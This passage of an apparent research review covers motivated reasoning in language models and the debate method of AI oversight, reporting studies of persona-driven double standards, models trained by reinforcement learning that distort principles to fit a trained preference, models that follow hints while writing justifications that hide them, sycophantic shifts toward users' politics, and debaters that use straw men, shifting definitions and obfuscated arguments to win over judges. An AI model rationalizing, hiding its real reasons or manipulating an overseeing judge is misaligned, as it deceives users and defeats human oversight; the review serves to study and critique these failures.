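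The claim that safety training is to blame is also untested, since the study includes no models without such training. DeflectBench suggests that newer models can attack an opponent's character but often reply in other ways. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so almost every time they were asked, as did Claude and GPT-5.5 when the purpose was teaching. But writing an insult on request is easier than judging when an opponent's character is relevant. To test that judgement, researchers could mix accusations that depend on the accuser's word with accusations that anyone can check, and see whether a model questions the accuser's honesty only in the first case.

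## Do models reason toward conclusions they already favour?

Some models reason toward conclusions that a role or further training has led them to favour. There is less evidence that models do this otherwise, partly because it is hard to say what an ordinary model favours.

In people, motivated reasoning starts from wanting a conclusion, and researchers disagree about whether a language model wants anything. Asking the model doesn't settle this. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares five models' reports of their motivation with their behaviour, notes that a model may be unable to describe its motivational state and that its description may not predict what it does.

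A behavioural test can check whether a model's standard of evidence changes with the conclusion the evidence supports, without settling whether the model wants that conclusion to be true. For example, a model would fail if it were given two equally good studies of coffee and faulted only the one that found harm.

The test has a weakness, because a reader with no stake in the answer can also trust the two studies differently. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that coffee is harmless and thinks that 80% of studies are reliable. A reliable study gets the right answer, while an unreliable one is no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule:

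P(reliable | finds no harm) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.88

P(reliable | finds harm) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

The reader trusts the surprising study half as much, despite having no preference about the conclusion. A better test would therefore change which conclusion the model favours without changing what it knows. Researchers have tried this by assigning models a role, giving them the kinds of cues that motivate people, and rewarding them during training for choosing one option.

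### Models with a persona

In 2025, Dash and colleagues reported human-like motivated reasoning in models prompted to adopt a persona, which is a description of a character. According to *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of how personas react to Spanish politicians' posts, Dash and colleagues found that political personas judge evidence by how well it fits their assigned identity.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) found a similar double standard in judgements of hate speech. They had models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented characters, and kept the characters whose answers were most extreme. The models then judged 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that human labellers had marked as hateful. The table gives the percentage of these posts that two of the models flagged as hateful.

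| Group attacked | Llama 3.1 8B, left persona | Llama 3.1 8B, right persona | Llama 3.1 70B, left persona | Llama 3.1 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 51.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 | 42.0 | 61.2 | 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 68.0 |

In the smaller model, left-wing personas flagged more attacks regardless of the target, so they were stricter but not partisan. In the larger one, personas on each side flagged more of the attacks on their own side. Qwen 2.5 32B showed the same partisan pattern less strongly. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, but three models from two families are too few to establish that.

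These effects would not have shown up in an ordinary accuracy score, since personas changed Qwen's accuracy on a general hate speech dataset only from 80.8% to 81.3%. All of the political posts were hateful, so they can't show whether a model with a partisan persona would also flag fair criticism of its own side.

Legal roles produced a weaker effect. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 Swiss court decisions as a judge, as a lawyer for one side, or with no role. The summaries written as lawyers left out more facts. To measure slant, the researchers subtracted the share of unfavourable facts in each summary from the share of favourable ones. When the models wrote as defence lawyers, the difference was 1 or 4 percentage points in the client's favour, depending on which model marked the summaries. But the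 summaries with no role favoured the defendant by nearly 5 points, so the role can't explain the slant.

Three people with Swiss legal training saw a clearer difference. They judged all of o1's defence summaries, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries, to be favourable to the defence. However, the defence prompt told the model to set out arguments for the client and rebut the other side's. A model that follows such a prompt is doing what a lawyer does openly, so the difference is hardly evidence of a hidden bias.

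### Models without a persona

Pate and colleagues repeated four experiments on American political opinion, published between 2013 and 2016, with ten models from five companies. They gave the models the cues but didn't assign them a character to play. The newest models included Claude 4.5 Haiku and Mistral Small 4.

In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law and rated their support for it. Some expected to justify their party affiliation later, a cue meant to make them think as partisans. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, a cue meant to make them aim for accuracy. The partisan cue moved people towards their party's position, while the accuracy cue made no difference. In another experiment, people followed their party more when they read that the parties were far apart on an issue.

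Each experiment had between 12 and 26 versions, with different cues and arguments. Pate and colleagues checked whether the versions that raised support among people also raised it among models, using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs of versions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means people and the model ranked the versions identically, and a tau near 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. GPT-4o mini scored 0.53 on the energy law but −0.26 on the experiment about party differences. No model showed a strong match on any of the four.

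Many comparisons are missing because the models often declined to give an opinion. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to appear in all four experiments, and Claude 4.5 Haiku didn't answer often enough to appear in any. The result therefore rests on fewer than ten models, and it provides the least evidence about models that avoid political opinions.

### How both findings can hold

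A partisan cue reminds people of a side they already belong to. A model with no persona has no party affiliation to justify, so the cue may have no effect. A partisan persona gives the model an affiliation. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with a neutral persona generally avoided strongly endorsing political messages that used persuasion techniques, while models with partisan personas became much more polarized.

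The studies also measured different things. Civelli and colleagues compared a model playing one side with the same model playing the other. Pate and colleagues compared models with people, so a model could have a double standard that differs from the human one and still get a tau of zero.

One result counts against this reconciliation. When Pate and colleagues gave some of the models demographic descriptions to adopt, the human pattern still didn't appear. But they tried this in only one experiment, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, which used politicized claims about science instead of appeals to party loyalty. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a model playing a committed Democrat or Republican would respond in the other experiments.

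Even where personas do produce a double standard, the model may only be imitating a partisan. A person asked to write as a partisan will include the partisan's unfair judgements, and a model trained on partisan writing can do the same. Whether the bias is imitated or real matters less in practice, because a model moderating content with a slanted persona would treat the two sides unequally either way.

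### After training on a preference

Reinforcement learning comes closer than prompting to giving a model a preference of its own, because it changes the model itself. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer one option, then instructed the model to prefer the other.

They used three kinds of task. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests and then told it to avoid harm. The other two ask for a choice between options. In the "now or later" task, the model recommends either an immediate reward or a larger one that takes longer to arrive. In the "risky or safe" task, it recommends either a certain, middling outcome or a gamble that could turn out better or worse. For these two tasks, the experiment had three steps:

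1. The model wrote 16 answers to each training question, reasoning before each one. An answer scored 1 if it recommended the option the researchers had chosen to reward, and 0 otherwise.
2. Training made a highest-scoring answer more likely and a lowest-scoring one less likely. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds, with about 230 questions in each.
3. After training, the model answered about 60 new questions with a "constitution" in its prompt, which was a list of principles favouring the opposite option.

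As training went on, the model followed the constitution less often. Its reasoning increasingly distorted the principles to fit the trained preference and seldom dismissed them openly. In one case, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate reward. It misread a principle about helpfulness and played down one about creating value on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year".

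This happened in both directions. A version trained to play safe found reasons for caution in principles that favoured risk, and a version trained to take risks did the reverse. Both started as the same model, so its original beliefs about risk can't explain the difference. Training may have taught each version that its option was correct, which is slightly different from making it favour that option. But a version that merely disagreed with a principle could have stated its disagreement, and these versions instead wrote as if they were applying the principle.

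To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). It read the constitution, the question, the reasoning and a description of warning signs such as vague statements and jumps in logic. One of the two researchers then scored 50 examples on the same scale. The model's and the researcher's scores were identical in 27 cases and within a point in 46. When the researchers divided the scale into 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa was 0.80.

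That is good agreement, but all 50 examples came from a single round of one task. Gemini could also detect when an answer broke the rules, and its scores for motivated reasoning rose as obedience fell, so some of the increase may reflect disobedience rather than worse reasoning. Including cases where the model breaks a principle for an honest, well-argued reason would help check this.

The prompt also asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to defend a decision it has already made. Howe and Carroll tried a stricter prompt without that step. The models obeyed more often, but in most tasks obedience still declined over training and motivated reasoning usually increased, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and used only this one small model.

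A model could reason toward a conclusion it already favours and still describe that reasoning accurately. This differs from unfaithful reasoning, where the written steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer. In either case, plausible reasoning can lead a weaker model to approve an answer it would have rejected without seeing the reasoning.

Motivated reasoning can also appear without any special training. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one of the options. The models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that never mentioned the hint. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. These classifiers could predict motivated reasoning before the model had written any of it, about as accurately as a language model that read the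 full reasoning.

This suggests that the models often favoured the hinted answer before they produced an argument for it. A hint can be legitimate evidence, and a model that wrote "the hint suggests C, and I have no better reason" would be reasoning openly. The fault is in presenting other reasons as the basis for the answer.

### Double standards in politics

Researchers can run a version of the behavioural test on ordinary models, with no persona or extra training, by making the same request about two opposing political subjects and comparing the replies. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 pairs, including socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked models to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, and worded each request five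 ways, for a total of 1,000 paired requests.

In one example, a model wrote a ten-part attack on Christianity. When asked for the same about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion and offered to criticize particular laws, practices and movements instead. Each reply might seem defensible alone, but comparing them shows that the model distinguished Islam from its worst followers and mostly failed to do the same for Christianity.

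Phan and colleagues sorted such differences into seven categories:

- Information selection, such as citing only the facts that suit one side.
- Framing and emphasis, such as burying an inconvenient point in the middle of a paragraph.
- Linguistic manipulation, such as writing that one side "noted" something and the other "claimed" it.
- Agency and causality, such as blaming one side's failures on character and the other's on circumstances.
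- Sourcing and authority, such as a respectful label for one side's experts and a dismissive one for the other's.
- Rhetorical deflection, which includes straw men, personal attacks and whataboutism.
- Epistemic double standards, which cover the burden of proof.

The last category contains two techniques. Asymmetric scepticism means demanding strong evidence and caveats from one side while accepting the other's claims at face value. "Weaponized nuance" means calling an issue complex only when the simple conclusion is unwelcome. These techniques come closest to motivated reasoning as psychologists study it. However, the published scores combine all seven categories, so they don't show how often models shift the burden of proof.

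The study used two measures. For sentiment consistency, a judge model read both replies together and rated the difference in their rhetoric as absent, slight or frequent. For helpfulness consistency, it rated each reply separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Higher percentages are better on both measures. The table also includes results from an even-handedness test that Anthropic released in 2025, which checks whether a model treats opposing requests alike, either helping with both or declining both.

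| Model | Sentiment consistency (%) | Helpfulness consistency (%) | Anthropic's even-handedness test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3 14B after consistency training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |

The leading models mostly help both sides but write about them differently. Political leaning alone doesn't explain this, since a model can hold a firm view and still apply the same standards to everyone. In a separate test of policy preferences, Grok 4.3 was closer to the middle than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, yet its sentiment consistency was the lowest of the three.

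The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the score averages how helpful the replies are. If a helpful reply counts as 1, a partly helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, a model that always helps the left and never the right scores 50%, the same as a model that gives both sides partly helpful replies.

The pairs also don't control the evidence the way the two coffee studies would. Jane Fonda and Clint Eastwood differ in more than their labels, as do empathy and logic, so a fair writer might have more to criticize in one than in the other. Low sentiment consistency could partly reflect such differences.

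### Training and testing for even-handedness

For the training, Phan and colleagues first generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro then placed each of Qwen's replies on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 halfway between the two examples. The reward for these replies was

reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness

The balance score is highest at 3. The two scores are multiplied, so a refusal scores zero however balanced it is. Training on a second set of prompts rewarded helpfulness alone. The training used only about 1,000 prompts, and a different model, GPT-5.5, judged the results.

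The main risk is that the midpoint between two slanted answers may not be accurate. Phan and colleagues' own list of techniques includes false balance, giving a fringe view the same weight as a well-supported one. They argue that their method affects only contested framing and leaves consensus positions intact. A good test of this claim would use topics on which the evidence clearly favours one side.

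Laboratories also instruct models to be even-handed, as Anthropic does in the system prompt for Claude on its website. When Phan and colleagues added that prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Claude became more balanced mainly by helping less with both sides.

OpenAI published its own evaluation of political bias in 2025. According to Phan and colleagues, it scores single replies for five kinds of bias and doesn't compare how much a model helps each side. Such a test can catch loaded language, but some double standards are visible only when a reply is compared with the model's reply to a matching request from the other side.

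### Loaded words and the user's politics

The conclusion a model favours may also depend on who is asking. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use the term ideological mimicry for a shift in a model's political stance towards the position the user's message conveys. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored each answer on a five-point scale.

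One part of the study changed only the loaded terms in a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". In the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, this moved answers by 0.88 points on average and reversed the model's side in 16.9% of pairs. The three closed models changed sides in only 4.2% of pairs, and GPT-6 Luna accounted for most of those reversals. On multiple-choice questions, it changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

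The terms don't mean exactly the same thing, so some change in a model's answer may be reasonable. A reversal is harder to defend because the policy is the same. The reversal rate for written answers is uncertain. For the open-weight models, it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model judged the answers.

Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.22 points in the open-weight models, but this is a poor measure of inconsistency. Suppose a model gives 4 out of 5, or "agree", to both "Immigration puts pressure on public services" and "Immigration helps the economy grow". To put both answers on one political scale, the researchers subtract the first from 6, which gives 2. The model appears to have shifted two points, although both statements can be true.

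Models also answered the same questions differently depending on whether a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative. The gap was 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. The political gap looks more like sycophancy than reasoning toward a conclusion the model already favours, because the side it prefers changes with the user. The study also measured the positions models took, not how they weighed the evidence for them.

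Standards can shift even when the user expresses no opinion. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) had simulated users talk about their work before asking how wrong an act was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36 points across 20 professions, and it rated cheating most harshly when the user was a casino pit boss. The questions named the acts without details, so the model may have imagined a different offence for each user. A casino worker and a teacher probably mean different things by "cheating".

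This kind of adaptation doesn't necessarily spread to other subjects. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had users state their position on abortion and then asked about gun control in the same conversation. Only Grok's answers on guns varied with the user's position on abortion. On a scale where 10 means strict gun control, its answers averaged 3.1 for strongly pro-life users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else.

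## Do judges see through the dishonest side in a debate between models?

A debater assigned an answer starts with the conclusion and looks for reasons, as a partisan does. The oversight method called debate tries to make use of this by having two models argue for opposite answers while a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The judge may know too little to answer the question alone, but each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

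Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Honesty is the best way to win if that claim is true, but if it is false, debate may reward judge hacking, in which a model wins the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

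### How a debate can expose a lie

In the basic game, both models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska. The debate can stay short because each statement answers the one before it, so the judge follows a single line of argument instead of comparing everything about the two places.

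The same approach can check a calculation that is too long for the judge to repeat. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. Bob asks for her count in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob challenges a false one. After about 20 rounds of halving, a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

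Irving and colleagues describe the power of longer debates with a formula. Let H be the judge, q the question, x Alice's statement and y Bob's reply. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is some statement x such that, for every reply Bob could make, the judge is convinced. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With perfect debaters and enough turns, a judge that can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could only settle problems whose solutions are quick to check.

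The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. When the judge, a simple image classifier, saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters had to show real pixels from the image, so they could choose misleading ones but couldn't invent any. Irving and colleagues also require that when debaters reveal small parts of a large document, those parts be genuine. But a debater writing ordinary sentences can misquote the document or the opponent.

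### Changing the meaning of a claim

A straw man interrupts the exchange because it replies to a claim the opponent didn't make. If Bob treated Alice's passport objection as a claim that nobody can ever visit Bali, he could easily refute that claim. Alice would then have to spend her next turn restating her actual objection, and the judge might believe that Bob had answered it.

Shifting definitions also undermine the halving method. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A dishonest debater says that there are five, with three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". When the opponent challenges either count, the debater defends it by including 5 in that half. Each defence works alone, but no single meaning of "between" supports the whole argument.

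| Where 5 belongs | Three primes in the first half? | Two primes in the second half? | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | Yes (2, 3, 5) | Yes (5, 7) | The total counts 5 twice |
| First half only | Yes (2, 3, 5) | No (only 7) | The second count |
| Second half only | No (only 2 and 3) | Yes (5, 7) | The first count |

Irving and colleagues avoid this in their version by defining the ranges so that each number belongs to exactly one half. Ordinary language is harder to define this precisely. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano (2020), describes trials in which people debated physics puzzles before human judges. One puzzle involved a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together, and a debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was being challenged.

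Dishonest debaters in these trials also avoided precise questions, steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments, and deliberately misinterpreted the other side. Some made only true claims that together gave a false impression. To limit evasion, Barnes and Christiano introduced a fixed format in which each debater lists claims and objects to particular claims on the opponent's list, and the next round deals with one of those objections. This should also make it harder to use straw men, since each objection must target a claim the opponent listed.

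Their remedy for shifting definitions is cross-examination:

1. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the program saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant, for instance whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.
3. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning.
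4. If the copy gives a consistent answer, the opponent attacks whichever step fails under that meaning. If its answers conflict with each other or with the debater's later defence, the opponent quotes the contradiction to the judge.

If the copy says that 5 belongs only to the first half, the opponent can challenge the second count, and the debater can no longer defend that count by including 5. An ordinary record of commitments would contain only the ambiguous sentence, but cross-examination lets the opponent find out what the speaker meant by it. The same procedure might work against goalpost-shifting, because an opponent could ask the earlier copy what evidence it would accept.

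Cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of those two claims is false but can't tell which, since knowing would be a large step towards factoring the number.

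Checking steps at random doesn't solve the problem. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw, a debater who can check 20 steps has a 2% chance of finding it. When the debater doesn't find it, the flawed argument looks to the judge much like an honest one whose opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would cause trouble in practice, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. But as far as they could tell, a debater could construct less recognizable arguments for every physics puzzle they had studied, and they had no solution to this.

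### Debate experiments in 2023 and 2024

The early experiments mostly used reading comprehension questions about a text that the judge couldn't read in full. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters wrote freely and quoted evidence from the text, and judges reported how confident they were. The study dropped the original proposal's rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, especially when the researchers selected for persuasive arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that same year that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025),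 a review from Google DeepMind, makes the same point about weak model judges. Much of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters giving judges information they lacked.

### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

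The study included 507 people in five experiments. In the basic debate, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Judges in consultancy could question the consultant, but they had no opponent to tell them what the consultant had left out.

Of the 92 people in the debate group, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Guessing between two statements would give about 46 right answers, so a score of 53 could easily be luck. The group also happened to start below chance, about ten points lower than the consultancy group, so its accuracy would have risen even if everybody had guessed again. The experiment gives some evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs, but the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten.

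Judges were more often right when they were confident. When Carro and colleagues pooled the basic debates with those that people went on to discuss in groups, 61.3% of the judgments made straight after the debate were right. Of the 27.6% of judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

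The model judges came from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often six of them chose the true statement when the researchers hadn't given them any beliefs to adopt.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | No |
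| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer the questions, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the six, did no better than chance after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy, and by about as much with debate.

Carro and colleagues also told some model judges to hold a true or false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. With a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly, from 91% to 93%. It seems to have used the debate to support whatever it had been told to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief went from 4% to 20%, so debate could improve other judges' accuracy, though not by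 much. The judges had instructions both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, and some models may have given more weight to the first instruction.

In groups of three or seven judges that were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a true belief during discussion than a false one. In groups that mixed different models, judges in the minority were more likely to give up false beliefs. The judges in the mixed groups also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

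If lies were much easier to refute than to defend, the human judges should have done better than 57.6%. But the debates were short, used ordinary prose and had no cross-examination. The debaters also had no shared document to quote from, so when their factual claims conflicted, the judge often couldn't check either one. The results are fair evidence about simple debate, but not about the stricter formats Barnes and Christiano designed.

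### When one side uses tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, controlled how the debaters argued, which Carro and colleagues didn't do. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The models could interpret the evidence differently but weren't allowed to invent any.

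Each debate had six turns. Both sides described the case, then argued for their suspect, then replied to the other side. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments and reply to use one of four techniques:

- Anchoring tries to tie the judge's verdict to information given early on.
- Verbosity makes the case longer.
- Jargon makes it sound more technical or legal.
- The fallacy version uses flawed reasoning, chosen from seven types that include straw men, false dilemmas and hasty generalizations.

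The techniques were used equally often to help the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. Two versions of each combination of story, technique and side, plus one plain debate per story, gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. After exclusions, there were 369 judges, who each judged one debate and received a bonus if they named the culprit.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect with a logistic model. Let p be the probability that a judge sides with the first speaker, and let X be 1 if the first speaker uses a technique, −1 if the second speaker does, and 0 if neither does. Then

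log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βX

shift = ½ × [p when X = 1 − p when X = −1]

Using the technique shifted judges toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In a debate that would otherwise split judges evenly, about 59% would choose that side. The shift is half the difference between the first speaker's share of judges when that speaker uses the technique and when the opponent does. For example, shares of 60% and 42.8% would give a shift of 8.6 points.

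| Technique | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four effects is statistically significant on its own. The result for fallacies is compatible with a large advantage, no advantage or a small disadvantage, and the study gives no separate figure for straw men. The result for verbosity is also hard to interpret because the longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, so judges may have been persuaded by a relevant reason rather than by length.

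The way Liu and colleagues selected the debates probably made the effect larger. Six models judged each rewritten debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect was therefore measured on tricks that had already worked on at least one model. It is a poor guide to how much an average fallacy helps, but a better guide to what might happen when a debater has been trained to win and has learned which tricks work.

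A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the tricks. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's turns but left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so if the rewritten side used a straw man, the opponent didn't point it out. The claim behind debate is that an opponent can expose a lie, and an experiment in which the opponent can't react doesn't test that directly. The study does show that judges don't reliably discount manipulative arguments on their own, even with the opposing case in front of them.

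Only 30% of judges who read a rewritten debate correctly said which side was biased, and 11% named the manipulation technique. Those who identified the biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a trick may therefore protect people from it. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

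The judges were also bad at identifying the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or a little over half on average. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but each story kept the same order in every debate. With only four stories, the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier. The stories were also deliberately hard, since the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had found most suspicious. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other explanations, which suggests that a checklist directing judges to such evidence might help.

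### The cost of misrepresenting an opponent

A trick that wins over some judges may also make them trust the debater less. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested this with written conversations between two people about which of two charities should receive a donation. The first speaker gave two arguments for one charity. Depending on the version, the second speaker restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them or didn't mention them, and then always gave the same argument for the other charity.

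Three experiments with 200 people each measured trustworthiness, reasonableness and persuasion on seven-point scales. Speakers who misrepresented the other side's arguments scored 0.35 points lower for trustworthiness and 0.67 points lower for reasonableness than speakers who didn't mention those arguments. But misrepresentation made no significant difference to how far readers agreed with the second speaker or which charity they would choose.

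This is only partly reassuring for debate. Readers penalized the speaker's conduct but sensibly still judged the charities on the reasons given for them. A debate judge also has to choose an answer, so a debater could look unfair for using a straw man and still win. Younis suggests that the loss of trust might matter later, when a speaker asks the audience to take something on trust. The experiments ended after one exchange, so they couldn't test this.

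The misrepresentations were also easy to spot. They appeared directly below the original arguments, and readers in a separate test rated their accuracy at 2.54 out of 7, compared with 4.88 for the faithful versions. They weren't complete straw men either, because the second speaker misstated the opposing arguments but didn't attack the false versions. Younis cites a 2009 study by Bizer and colleagues in which straw men did win support for a political candidate when readers had little personal stake in the election. People hired to judge long debates on unfamiliar subjects may have similarly little stake in the outcome.

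### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater on the false side might also be less convincing because it doesn't believe what it is arguing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They treated a model as believing an answer if it gave that answer consistently, including when they reworded the question. Four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then debated each other, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

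All four models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. The 2025 paper presents this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But in debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time on average, regardless of which model argued for it. If the debaters and the judge tended to share opinions, a debater would win more often when defending its own answer because the judge already agreed with it.

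A second test supports this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which were which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and tending to cite more evidence. So visibly worse arguments don't explain why the debaters lost on those sides. Since the questions had no agreed right answers, the experiment can't show whether a judge would recognize a false claim.

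The same study let models choose a side after reading a description of the judge, whose views the researchers had designed to conflict with the model's own. The models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour, but rarely did so when they knew nothing about the judge. Most debate experiments assign sides, but a debater that knows the judge's views could still tailor its arguments to them. Carro and colleagues prevented this in their 2026 experiments by not telling the debaters what the judges believed.

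## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

In most of the debates described so far, models argued with the skills they already had. Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. This training should produce honest critics and more careful answers if critics win by finding real errors, but it will teach critics to sound certain or misquote the other side if that is how they win.

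### Judge hacking without an opponent

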